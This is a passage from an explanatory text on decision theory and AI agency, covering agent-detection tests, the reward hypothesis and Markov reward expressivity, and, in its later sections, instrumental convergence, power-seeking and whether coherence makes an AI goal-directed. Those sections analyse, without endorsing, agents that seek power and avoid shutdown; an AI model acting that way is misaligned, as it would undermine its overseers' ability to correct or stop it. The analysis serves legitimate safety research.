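The random triangle shows a limitation of the test, which can only classify things as agents or devices. Giving each of the four moves a probability of one quarter at every step would have predicted the triangle's path slightly better than either description did. The triangle was classified as a device only because the agent description predicted its path even less well.

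Shah's function can't make the triangle an agent in these experiments, because the only goals allowed are the four balloons. Orseau and colleagues also describe a general version that allows any computable goal but gives less weight to goals that need longer programs. Shah's function doesn't favour the agent description there either, because writing it down means writing down the whole policy. But if computing time isn't counted, a device can contain a program that works out the best actions for any goal, so describing an agent as a device is never much longer than describing it as an agent. If devices are penalised for computing time while agents aren't penalised for planning, almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. How heavy it should be is a matter of choice, and they accept that whether something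 is an agent depends partly on the observer.

This use of simplicity is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent usually takes the best action for its goal, which excludes the triangle that hates the magenta balloon and plans badly. They ask whether assuming a goal helps to predict the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann let both the goal and the planner vary, and ask which goal is the agent's true one.

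### Changing the circumstances

A triangle heading for a balloon and one following a fixed list of moves might take the same path. We could tell them apart by moving the balloon. Jørgensen and colleagues use this idea to define agency. They model a system as a set of variables, each with a mechanism, which is the rule that determines its value. A decision-maker's mechanism is its policy. The decision-maker is an agent with a given utility function if its policy is rational for that function under every setting of the other mechanisms. A policy is rational, in the usual sense, if no other policy would have a higher expected utility. The agent is non-trivial if its policy also differs between at least two of those settings.

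The twitching robot is not a non-trivial agent, because it twitches whatever happens elsewhere. An ordinary thermostat isn't one either, though this is less obvious. Suppose someone rewires the heater so that turning it on cools the room. A person who wanted to be warm and knew about the rewiring would turn the heater off when she felt cold, but the thermostat would still turn it on.

AlphaGo's trained network also fails this test. If the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, it would still play for more territory. Orseau and colleagues would call it an agent because its goal gives a short description of its play. On the causal definition, only the larger system that includes its training could qualify, since training under the new rules would have produced a different policy.

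Requiring the policy to change isn't enough to make the definition informative. A door that sticks whenever someone alters the heating responds to a change elsewhere in the house and, like everything else, maximises a constant function, so it counts as a non-trivial agent with a constant utility function. The definition is informative only if we specify a function that gives different scores to different outcomes, then check whether the system's policy changes in the way needed to maximise it. The door would fail this test for any function that rewards letting people through.

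Jørgensen and colleagues also apply the idea to groups. They prove that, under certain conditions, a whole can't be a non-trivial agent if each of its parts follows a fixed rule regardless of what the others do, so a crowd of twitching robots is no more of an agent than one robot. They then simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that vote on how much to pollute. After altering the citizens' preferences, they tried to predict each country's pollution by treating the country as a single agent with its own utility function. When each country adopted the median vote, the errors were 89 per cent smaller than if they had predicted no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the errors were 9 per cent larger. Chance makes such a country hard to predict by any method, but treating it as an agent gave no advantage, even though each citizen had a utility function.

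## When a goal can be written as points added up over time

A utility function over whole histories can fit any behaviour, so describing an agent with one is informative only if we restrict what the scores can depend on. Reinforcement learning imposes a strict restriction. The agent receives a number called a reward at each step, and the score of a history is the sum of its rewards. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal can be written this way, which is a much stronger claim than that every goal corresponds to some utility function over histories.

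Suppose ten different things can happen at each step. Then there are 100,000 possible five-step histories, and a utility function can give each of them any score. If the reward depends only on the latest step, which makes it a Markov reward, ten numbers determine all 100,000 scores. This makes the problem much easier, because the agent doesn't have to remember the past to know what its next step is worth. But most utility functions over histories don't correspond to any Markov reward.

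### Goals, rewards and trained systems

The reward hypothesis concerns whether a reward can express a goal, not what a system will pursue after training on that reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine that Alice has a task in mind and writes a reward function for it, and that Bob, a learning agent, tries to maximise the total reward. They assume that Bob maximises whatever reward Alice writes, and ask whether she can always write one that conveys her task.

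A real trained system may not be like Bob. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) note in *Scalar reward is not enough* that evolution favours animals that reproduce, but the animals themselves pursue food, water, company and sex, and may not represent reproduction as a goal. In the same way, a program rewarded for winning games might come to pursue something that merely accompanied winning during training. Designers also use some rewards only as hints. A robot that has to leave a building might get points for approaching the door, although approaching it has no value in itself. So a reward function in the training code doesn't show that the trained system computes the reward and pursues it.

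### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking of lotteries over finite histories, so they need a way to compare policies that run forever. They count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, the agent always ranks the first policy's lottery over histories so far at least as high as the second's. For example, a savings plan that trails another for two years and then stays ahead for good is the better plan.

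If the preferences satisfy the four axioms of expected utility, there is a utility function u over histories, and we can easily turn it into rewards. When the agent takes step t after history h, its reward is the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

Suppose the utility starts at 0 and is 2, 1 and 5 after each of three steps. If each reward is the change in utility, the rewards are 2, −1 and 4, which add up to the final utility of 5. Any goal that obeys the four axioms can be written as rewards added up over time in this way. But each of these rewards depends on the entire history, and Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent or observer with limited memory might be unable to compute them.

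A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Let A and B be two lotteries over what happens next, and write t·A for step t followed by A. The axiom requires that putting t in front of both A and B multiplies the difference in their utilities by a fixed number γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)).

The number γ(t) is a discount on whatever follows t. It can depend on t, but not on A or B.

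An axiom about preferences shouldn't mention utilities, so Bowling and colleagues restate this using lotteries. If we move the negative terms to the other side and divide by 1 + γ(t), each side becomes the expected utility of a lottery, and the axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between the two:

1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A.

If γ(t) is 1, both lotteries are fair coin flips. Let t be a dull bus ride, A a concert and B a film. In the first lottery, heads gives the bus ride and then the concert, and tails gives the film. In the second, heads gives the bus ride and then the film, and tails gives the concert. The chances of the ride, the concert and the film are the same in both lotteries, and the agent must not care which entertainment follows the ride. If the ride halves the enjoyment of whatever follows it, γ(t) is 1/2 and the probabilities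 of heads and tails become 2/3 and 1/3.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if they correspond to a utility function in which the empty history scores 0 and

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h),

where r is a Markov reward. To derive this from the axioms, let A be the history h and let B be the empty history. The first equation for the axiom then becomes u(t·h) = u(t) + γ(t)·u(h), so the reward for a step is the utility of a history containing only that step. With rewards of 4, 2 and 6 and a discount of 1/2 throughout, for example, a history scores 4 + ½ × (2 + ½ × 6) = 6.5.

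An ordinary utility function still represents the same preferences if we add a constant to every score, but adding a constant to every reward can change which behaviour the agent prefers. A robot that loses one point per step until it finds the exit will hurry. If we add two points to every reward, it gains a point per step and will stay inside as long as it can.

The preferences also determine how the rewards add up, by setting a discount factor at each step. A factor of 1 at every step gives a plain total, a constant factor below 1 gives later rewards less weight, and a factor of 0 can mark the end of an episode, such as a game.

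*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) reaches a similar result from an axiom that is easier to grasp, memorylessness. An agent that prefers one future to another must do so whatever happened beforehand. A traveller at a junction, for example, can't want to turn left if she arrived by train and right if she arrived by car. Together with the four original axioms, memorylessness gives each step a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. The multiplier can be greater than 1, so a step can make later rewards count for more. A plain sum of rewards, without multipliers, requires a stronger axiom.

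### One dose but not two

Suppose a hospital robot should bring a patient a painkiller from cupboard *a* or cupboard *b*, but not from both, because two doses would be harmful. A single dose has utility 1, so u(a) = u(b) = 1. Two doses are no better than none, so u(ab) = 0. These scores define an expected utility over histories, so the goal satisfies the first four axioms. But under a Markov reward, r(a) must equal u(a), which is 1, and therefore

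u(ab) = r(a) + γ(a)·u(b) = 1 + γ(a).

This is at least 1, but it should be 0. The goal violates the fifth axiom because a dose from *b* is better than nothing at the start but worse than nothing after a dose from *a*, and no discount between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference.

| History | Utility under the goal | r(a) = 1, r(b) = 1 | r(a) = 1, r(b) = −1 | Rewards with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
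| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *a* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *b* | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| *a*, then *b* | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| *b*, then *a* | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The totals in the table use no discounting. The rewards in the fourth column are right for every history except *b* alone. If cupboard *a* always has stock, a robot that maximises these rewards brings one dose from *a*, as it should. If *a* is empty, the robot brings nothing, although a dose from *b* would help. So a reward can produce the right behaviour in one environment without expressing the goal.

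We can repair the reward by letting the robot observe whether it has already made a visit. A first visit and a second visit become different steps, worth 1 and −1, so the rewards add up to the right score for every history. This takes only one bit of memory, but the preferences have to cover impossible sequences, such as a second visit without a first. Bowling and colleagues suggest weakening the fifth axiom so that it applies only to sequences that could occur.

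They also allow the rewards to depend on what a designer sees, which may be more than the agent sees. A nurse who counts the doses can give the robot exactly the right rewards. But if the robot can neither see nor remember its earlier visit, it still won't know whether to make another.

More complicated goals need more memory. In the extreme case, each observation includes the whole history and the reward is again r(t; h), which works for every goal that obeys the first four axioms. Whether a goal fits a Markov reward therefore depends on how much of the past we count as part of the latest step. We make the same kind of choice when we decide how much detail to include in an outcome.

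### Three ways to specify a task

Abel and colleagues consider three ways Alice could specify a task, and find that each allows tasks that no Markov reward can express. For example, suppose Bob walks back and forth between two rooms and plays either jazz or folk in each, and Alice wants different music in the two rooms.

| What Alice specifies | A task that no Markov reward expresses |
|---|---|
| A set of acceptable policies | Only the two policies that play different music in the two rooms are acceptable |
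| A ranking of policies | Both of those policies rank above both policies that play the same music |
| A ranking of histories of a fixed length | Jazz then folk, and folk then jazz, rank above jazz twice and folk twice |

No reward that depends only on the room Bob is in and what he plays there can work. Between them, the two acceptable policies play jazz once and folk once in each room, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The two pairs therefore have the same combined total, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones. A similar problem arises for a robot that should always move in the same direction on a grid but can observe only its position. It has four acceptable policies, one for each direction, and no Markov reward makes them all better than every other policy.

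Some goals can be written as a reward only under a looser standard. If Alice wants Bob to play jazz in at least one of two rooms, three of his four policies are acceptable. Any reward that makes those three equally good also makes folk in both rooms just as good. But if the acceptable policies only need to score higher than the unacceptable one, Alice can give Bob a point whenever he plays jazz.

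Abel and colleagues also describe two policies that differ only in what Bob would do in a room he never enters. No reward can distinguish them, but Bowling and colleagues reply that the two policies produce identical histories, so preferring one isn't a goal in their sense. The music task is a more serious problem for the reward hypothesis, since its two kinds of policy produce visibly different results. The task violates the fifth axiom because the better choice in the second room depends on what Bob played in the first.

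Alice can at least find out efficiently whether a suitable reward exists. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that calculates how often each relevant policy is expected to take each action in each state, giving later visits less weight. A policy's total reward is the sum of the unknown rewards, weighted by these frequencies. The algorithm looks for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same total, and a lower total to every unacceptable policy that differs from one of them by a single action. It either returns such rewards or reports that none exist.

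They ran this algorithm on small environments, most with four states and three actions, drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. Failures were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random sets aren't a good sample of what people want, but the experiment shows that failures aren't confined to contrived examples.

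Even when each environment has a reward that works, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. So Alice may need to know which environment Bob will be in before she can use a reward to tell him what she wants.

Using more than one reward can help. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, shows that for any set of deterministic policies, some list of several Markov rewards characterises it. In the music example, Bob could receive one kind of point for jazz and another for folk, and the acceptable policies would be those that earn some of both.

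### Risk and several objectives

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward to rank every policy correctly. They consider it too weak to require only that the desired policy be the best one, because any fixed rule from states to actions is optimal under some reward. Training rarely finds the best policy in complex environments, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

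They first consider agents with several rewards, and prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if some weighted sum of the original rewards does. This resembles a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955, which gives conditions under which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The result rules out four natural ways of combining rewards, except in trivial cases:

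- giving one reward strict priority over another
- maximising whichever reward has the smallest expected total
- reaching a target for as many rewards as possible
- maximising one reward while keeping another above a limit

The second of these fails even in a simple case. Suppose a robot earns either a floor point or a window point at each step, and wants the smaller of the two expected totals to be as large as possible. If it cleans only floors or only windows, the smaller total is zero. It does better by flipping a coin at each step to decide which to clean, because both expected totals are then above zero. But under any single reward for cleaning floors and windows, the expected total reward from flipping a coin is the average of the totals from the other two strategies, so it can't be higher than both.

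Caution is also hard to represent with Markov rewards. Expected utility theory can represent a cautious agent by making each extra point add less utility than the last, as Bernoulli did with money. If utility is the square root of total points, for example, the agent prefers a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing.

However, we can't generally build this curve into a Markov reward. If we ignore discounting, the new reward for a step worth 4 points would have to be 2, the square root of 4. Two such steps would then total 4, but the square root of their original total, 8, is about 2.83. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards use the same discount of at least 1/2 and rank all histories in the same order, their totals differ only in scale and zero point. This rules out the standard curves economists use to model caution.

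Memory again solves this problem. If the agent can observe its running total, we can give it a reward of 2 for the first step and 0.83 for the second. The same approach works if each state can be reached by only one route, because the state then shows which steps the agent took. But Skalse and Abate object that writing such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward may fail in another one.

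Memory solves some problems with risk, but not all of them. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1 for itself. If it dislikes variation enough, it chooses the opposite of what it received, so that its total is always 1. It must remember the first number to do this, and Bowling and colleagues note that adding that number to the state solves the problem.

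That gives the agent a reward with the right best policy, but not one that matches its whole ranking of lotteries. Suppose the agent scores a lottery by its average total minus three times the variance. It prefers a guaranteed 1 to a guaranteed 0. Mixing each equally with a guaranteed 0 turns the first into a coin flip between 1 and 0, which scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, and leaves the second unchanged, with a score of 0. The agent now prefers the second, which violates independence, so no reward can express its full preferences, however much the agent remembers.

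Skalse and Abate also discuss goals about what an agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". The robot doesn't have to return, but it must never enter a place it can't return from. A designer who knows the environment can list those places and penalise entering them. But no single Markov reward works in every environment, because whether a room is a trap depends on where its doors lead. This matters because designers often use reinforcement learning in environments they don't know in advance.

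### One reward or several

In 2021 Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup made the bolder proposal that maximising reward is enough to explain intelligence and its associated abilities. They suggested that an agent that gets a point for each round pebble it collects might learn to classify pebbles, understand tides, use tools and eventually build a company. They acknowledged that some researchers use several rewards or methods designed for risk, but considered these special cases. They argued that a single reward can already represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk.

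Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with one entry. They agree that one reward may be enough for abilities such as acquiring knowledge and imitating others. But they doubt that it can explain the full complexity of human language, in which a speaker may want to persuade someone without losing their trust. They also point out that a weighted sum can't pick out every reasonable compromise. A compromise such as the policy worth (4, 4) on two values can be the best option for what the agent wants without having the highest weighted sum under any choice of weights.

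Both sides are right, but about different comparisons. A single reward that can depend on the whole history can express any goal that obeys the four axioms, including many that no weighted sum can. Methods that use several rewards can also express goals that break the axioms, such as keeping an average within a limit.

Vamplew and colleagues' evidence from biology is less convincing. They argue that the brain has no single reward, partly because the value of food relative to water changes with hunger and thirst. But a single Markov reward can handle this if the agent observes its own hunger, for example by making food worth 5 points when an animal is hungry and 1 when it is full. Their evidence that animals have separate systems for different needs better supports a claim about how brains work, but it doesn't show that a single reward couldn't describe the resulting behaviour.

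Vamplew and colleagues also make practical arguments, which don't depend on whether a single reward is possible in principle. A self-driving car might have to balance travel time, energy use and the risk of harm. If it has learned about each separately, its operators can change the balance without retraining it from the beginning, and can find out which trade-off led to a bad decision. A car trained only on the combined number has no record of how each part contributed. Vamplew and colleagues also worry about the pebble collector, because nothing in its reward discourages it from harming people to get more pebbles. Using several rewards makes it easier to notice what is missing, but it doesn't guarantee safety, since someone still has to choose them.

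### Rewards as a notation

More recent work treats rewards as one of several ways to write down a goal. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) recommend keeping the reward hypothesis while staying aware of its assumptions. A designer who writes a Markov reward accepts all five axioms, and so cannot express goals with incomparable values or goals that treat risk as the Allais choosers do.

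In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to sentences. A reward of 7, like a utility of 7, means nothing by itself. Its meaning comes from the preferences over policies that the whole reward function produces, so two different reward functions can express the same goal.

Suppose a runner who wants a fast marathon time also gives herself a point for each minute she improves on her previous time. She can collect endless points by alternating between slow and fast runs, unless she also loses a point for each minute she slows down. With that penalty, the gains and losses cancel, and the extra points depend only on her first and last times. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that extra rewards of this kind, which track changes in a single quantity, leave the best behaviour unchanged. The runner's original rewards and her new ones therefore express the same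 goal, though the new ones may be easier to learn from.

Other notations can express goals that Markov rewards can't. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 notations in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. One of them, the reward machine, adds a small memory that switches between reward functions, much like the hospital robot's record of its first visit. Another uses logical statements such as "eventually reach the exit and never touch the fire". Each can express some task that the other can't. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive notations are too hard to optimise in general, and conclude that none is both the most expressive and easy to use with current techniques.

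*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the rewards but replaces their sum with other summaries, such as the largest reward, the smallest reward or the Sharpe ratio, which compares an investment's average return with its variability. Suppose one search for new drugs finds compounds with strengths 3, 3 and 3, and another finds 0, 0 and 8. The first search has the higher total, 9 against 8, but a chemist who needs one strong drug will prefer the second. Learning the best policy is still practical if the agent can calculate the summary one reward at a time. To find a maximum, it only has to compare the first reward with the maximum of the rest. For an average, it has to keep track of both the sum and the number of rewards.

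### A goal with no best policy

Even when a utility function exists, there may be no policy that maximises it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which an agent can collect a prize only once. If it acts at step t, it receives 1 − 1/t, so it gets 0.5 at step 2 and 0.99 at step 100. If it never acts, it receives nothing. Whenever the agent plans to act, it would do better to wait one more step. But if it keeps waiting forever, it gets zero, the worst possible result.

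Every history has a definite score, and the agent can rank any two policies by their expected scores, but no policy is best. Randomly choosing when to act doesn't help, because the agent could always improve a random plan by delaying it. The agent can still get close to the upper limit on its score. For example, if it acts at step 100, it falls only one hundredth of a point short.

The problem is a jump in the scores at infinity. A history in which the agent acts at step 1,000 has the same first 999 steps as one in which it never acts, yet the first scores 0.999 and the second scores 0. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which means that histories that agree for long enough have nearly equal scores. This condition differs from the continuity axiom, which concerns mixtures of lotteries.

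Discounting makes the scores in the example continuous. If each step of delay reduces the prize by a further 10 per cent, acting is worth 0.540 at step 3, 0.547 at step 4 and 0.525 at step 5, so the best policy is to act at step 4. But an agent that doesn't mind waiting has a different goal, which still has no best time to act.

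## What the assumption predicts once outcomes are specified

An observer who chooses the outcomes after watching an agent can fit a utility function to anything the agent does, so she can't use the function to predict what it will do next. If she decides in advance what the utilities are assigned to and what the agent believes, the assumption that it maximises expected utility yields predictions about choices she hasn't seen yet, and some of those predictions could turn out to be false.

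### What the model is good for

Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. They form 45 pairs and infinitely many lotteries, so no observer could test every choice. But if the agent satisfies the four axioms, an observer who knows which outcomes it likes best and least needs only eight more scores, one for each outcome in between. She can find each score in the same way as the banana's 0.7, from a gamble that the agent considers exactly as good as that outcome. She can then use the scores to predict how the agent ranks any two lotteries over the ten outcomes.

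The model also predicts how much an agent will value information. Savage's cook doesn't know whether her sixth egg is rotten. Suppose a six-egg omelette is worth 10 to her, a five-egg omelette 8 and no omelette 0, and she thinks the egg is good with probability 0.9. Breaking it into the omelette is worth 9, and throwing it away is worth 8. If she could find out first, she would use a good egg and throw away a rotten one, which is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8. That is 0.8 more than she can expect without finding out, so she will test the egg if the effort lowers her utility by less than 0.8. If she were 99 per cent sure the egg was good, a test would be worth only 0.08.

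Designers can use the same arithmetic to compare machines before building them. Suppose a delivery drone can take a shortcut that saves five minutes but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a crash. If the drone loses 1 point per minute and 1,000 points for a crash, the shortcut saves 5 points and loses 1 on average, so the drone takes it. If it loses 10,000 points for a crash, it takes the longer route. The choice also depends on the drone's beliefs. Levine imagines a pizza drone whose map labels a highway as the delivery address. It would leave the pizza on the highway under either scoring rule.

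Mathematicians can also prove theorems about maximisers in general. One, by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, shows how an observer who knows an agent's utility function can work out its beliefs from its choices. Levine illustrates the method with an agent that wants to cure patients and must choose between two treatments without knowing who has a hidden condition. Treatment A works only on patients with the condition, and treatment B only on patients without it. The observer varies the share of patients who have the condition, tells the agent the share each time, and notes when it switches treatments. If it switches at 40 per cent, it must consider the two treatments equally good at that point. So 0.4 times the success rate it expects from A among patients with the condition equals 0.6 times the rate it expects from B among patients without it. The agent therefore believes that A's success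 rate is one and a half times B's.

The full theorem covers agents that respond almost optimally to a large family of such changes. Their policies are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of whatever affects their utility, though the theorem doesn't show whether or how the agents store such a model internally. The reconstruction also requires knowing the utility function, since the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs.

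### The computation it assumes

Exact maximisation takes an impossible amount of computing except in small problems. For example, a program might run for several rounds, making a yes-or-no observation and then taking one of two actions in each. Its policy must specify an action for every sequence of observations it might have made.

| Rounds | Situations to plan for | Possible policies |
|---|---|---|
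| 3 | 14 | 16,384 |
| 5 | 62 | More than 4 quintillion |
| 10 | 2,046 | A number with 616 digits |

The program can avoid comparing whole policies by working backwards from the last round, but each extra round still multiplies the number of histories by four. Updating its beliefs also takes a lot of computation. If the state of the world consists of 100 yes-or-no facts, there are more than a million trillion trillion possible states, and in general an exact update by Bayes' rule has to sum probabilities over all of them.

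The model can make bad predictions even when we know exactly what an agent wants. If two chess players both want only to win, the model implies that both will play perfectly. It can't explain why one keeps beating the other, because the difference lies in how well they search for moves.

Levine describes an alternative from neuroscience that takes limited computing power into account. The goal of an "active predictor" is a probability distribution over the observations it would like to make, and it acts to make its observations unsurprising under that distribution. For example, if someone's goal distribution gives nearly all its weight to staying at 37°C, getting chilly counts as a surprise, so she dresses more warmly. Minimising expected surprise is the same as maximising expected utility if the utility of each observation is the logarithm of its probability under the goal.

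The active predictor differs in two ways. It restricts its beliefs to a family simple enough to compute with, and it gets a bonus for observations that it expects to be informative about the hidden state of the world. The cook tests an egg only if planning shows that the result could improve the omelette, whereas an active predictor might test an egg it had no use for, because it gets the bonus either way. The bonus replaces much of the planning that the cook would have to do, and takes far less computation.

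### Why random goals favour having options

If an agent maximises expected utility over known outcomes, we can predict something about its behaviour even if we know nothing about its goals. Suppose the agent faces two doors. Behind the left door it can pick any of three outcomes, and behind the right door there is only a fourth. If its utilities for the four outcomes are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. The agent therefore has a 75 per cent chance of going left, even if it doesn't value having a choice for its own sake.

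The prediction is less robust if taking an option lowers the agent's score. Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of agents that go left falls to 55 per cent if going left takes 0.2 off the score, and to 27 per cent if it takes off 0.5.

Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for what is now called instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means, such as staying alive and acquiring resources. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) works out how much of this idea follows from expected utility theory. He sought a more general result than earlier theorems about power-seeking, which usually assumed goals in the form of rewards added up over time, or a particular kind of environment.

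Tarsney's agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events, which ends in one of at least three possible outcomes. It maximises expected utility, its scores attach only to final outcomes, and it is certain that they won't change. To represent an observer's ignorance, Tarsney treats the scores as random and imposes three conditions:

- Swapping scores between outcomes doesn't make an assignment of scores any more or less likely.
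- Every region of possible assignments has a positive probability.
- The probability that all outcomes have the same score is zero, because an agent indifferent to everything has no goals.

On this account, an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. Tarsney gives four definitions of "wider" and proves what each implies for an agent with random scores choosing between options A and B.

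| A gives more power than B because | The agent's choice |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others | More likely to be A than B |
| For every lottery that B offers, A also offers all slight variations on it | A, with probability 1 |
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others, once we relabel the outcomes | At least as likely to be A as B |
| A also offers all slight variations on B's lotteries, once we relabel the outcomes | More likely to be A than B |

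For an example of the result with probability 1, suppose option B gives three outcomes an equal chance, and option A lets the agent choose one to have a 50 per cent chance, leaving the other two at 25 per cent each. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes prefers A and will take some risk to get it. An agent that scores one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 values A at 1/2 and B at 1/3, so it will try for A as long as the attempt has less than a 1/3 chance of leaving it with nothing.

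The two doors require relabelling because the outcome on the right isn't available on the left. Tarsney's general guarantee for such cases is weaker than 75 per cent because extra options can be worthless. Suppose going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while going down lets the agent choose between probabilities of (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down if it prefers outcome 2. With random scores, these preferences are equally likely, so the agent is as likely to go up as down, even though going down offers more choice.

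Some familiar examples of instrumental convergence fit this framework. A destroyed agent can't do anything, so it faces a single lottery. If it could have had the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives it that lottery and usually others too. Free information also never removes an option, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Money and energy fit less neatly, since Tarsney admits that supposing they help with every possible goal is an idealisation.

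J. Dmitri Gallow, a philosopher who doubts that agents would seek power by default, warned that some definitions of power make it true by definition that power is useful. Tarsney accepts that the simplest results are elementary, and that real options are rarely so easy to compare, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. He also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what agents with random scores tend to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes, and the agent can have either the ability to rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, or the ability to raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each.

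| Agent | Value of ruling one out | Value of raising one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes score 1, one scores 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome scores 1, three score 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. To predict which ability an unknown agent will choose, we need to know which kind of agent is more common, and we can't infer that from our ignorance about the agent.

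Options are easier to compare when one of them offers absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. That option has the highest possible expected utility for every maximiser, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining that much control, and less informative about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people have rivals and pursuing power is risky.

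### Scores for actions and whole histories

If the agent scores whole histories rather than outcomes, we can no longer predict which door it will choose. Suppose that behind each door the agent must press one of three buttons. On the left, the buttons lead to three different outcomes, and on the right they all lead to the same one. There are still four outcomes, three of them on the left, but there are now six histories, three on each side. If the agent's scores for histories are independent draws from one distribution, its favourite history is equally likely to be on either side, so the probability that it chooses the left door falls from 75 per cent to 50.

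Some predictions can still hold after this change. If the right-hand door shuts the agent down, the agent has no buttons to press there, so that side has one history and the left has three. The agent then goes left 75 per cent of the time again. Random scores over histories can therefore still favour avoiding shutdown, provided the histories end at shutdown.

An agent might also care about outcomes while liking or disliking certain actions. Suppose outcomes score between 0 and 1, and the agent gets a bonus of more than 1 for using a particular door, with either door equally likely to carry the bonus. The bonus outweighs any difference between outcomes, so half of all agents go left. Tarsney accepts that no prediction about power can hold with probability 1 if agents may have strong aversions to particular actions. But he thinks the weaker predictions might still hold, since an observer who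 knows nothing about an agent has no reason to expect it to dislike power-seeking rather than like it. In the door example, slightly more than half of all agents still go left if the bonus is a little below 1.

However, developers don't build AI systems by drawing scores at random, so whether these predictions apply to real systems depends on the preferences that training produces.

### Does consistency make an AI dangerous?

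Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* disputes the idea that an AI must pursue goals in the world just because it is too intelligent to be inconsistent. Shah points out that Omohundro's argument for instrumental convergence starts from systems that already have goals. He also questions the warning that a slightly wrong utility function leads to disaster. Suppose a function gives 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to all others. If its designer mistakenly gives a 1 to a history in which somebody stubs a toe, the worst result of the mistake is a stubbed toe. The warning makes more sense for functions that get a broad concept wrong, such as whether people care that their experiences are real, but these functions are few and unusual.

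Shah later made the same point by considering a world without chance, where the axioms require little more than transitivity. A dangerous AI should still be dangerous there, but it would be strange to infer that an AI will take over the world just because its ranking is transitive.

This is a claim about what follows from the axioms, so only a proof could overturn it. Shah thinks people probably will build goal-directed AI, and denies only that an AI's intelligence is enough to show that it is goal-directed. His argument relies on the possibility of an intelligent system without goals, such as one that predicts the world accurately but never uses its predictions to choose its actions. If systems regularly acquired goals as they became more capable, even though nothing in their training rewarded results, that would be evidence that intelligence and goals occur together in practice.

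Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that consistency can make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out. Suppose a digital assistant agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 for a membership that excludes the classes. An observer could invent a utility function that ranks this sequence of purchases first. But suppose the assistant actually wants the user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these differently in each comparison. It then has a reason to change, even though the observer's utility function fits its purchases.

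Grace compares this to two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Only the second car is likely to drive off once the argument is over. Similarly, two systems that behave alike today may behave differently after resolving their internal conflicts.

Grace also expects most systems that resolve such conflicts to become more goal-directed. An agent that will trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a rate of about twelve, and is much less likely to come to prefer one exact sequence of trades. With a fixed rate, it wastes less and gets more of what it wants because its trades no longer work against each other.

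AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), also by Grace, lists what an agent needs before it will correct its own inconsistency. It must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough for it to matter, take the loss as a reason to become consistent, and be able to change its own preferences. A designer with power over the agent could make the changes instead. Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure to become consistent is, and humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years under it.

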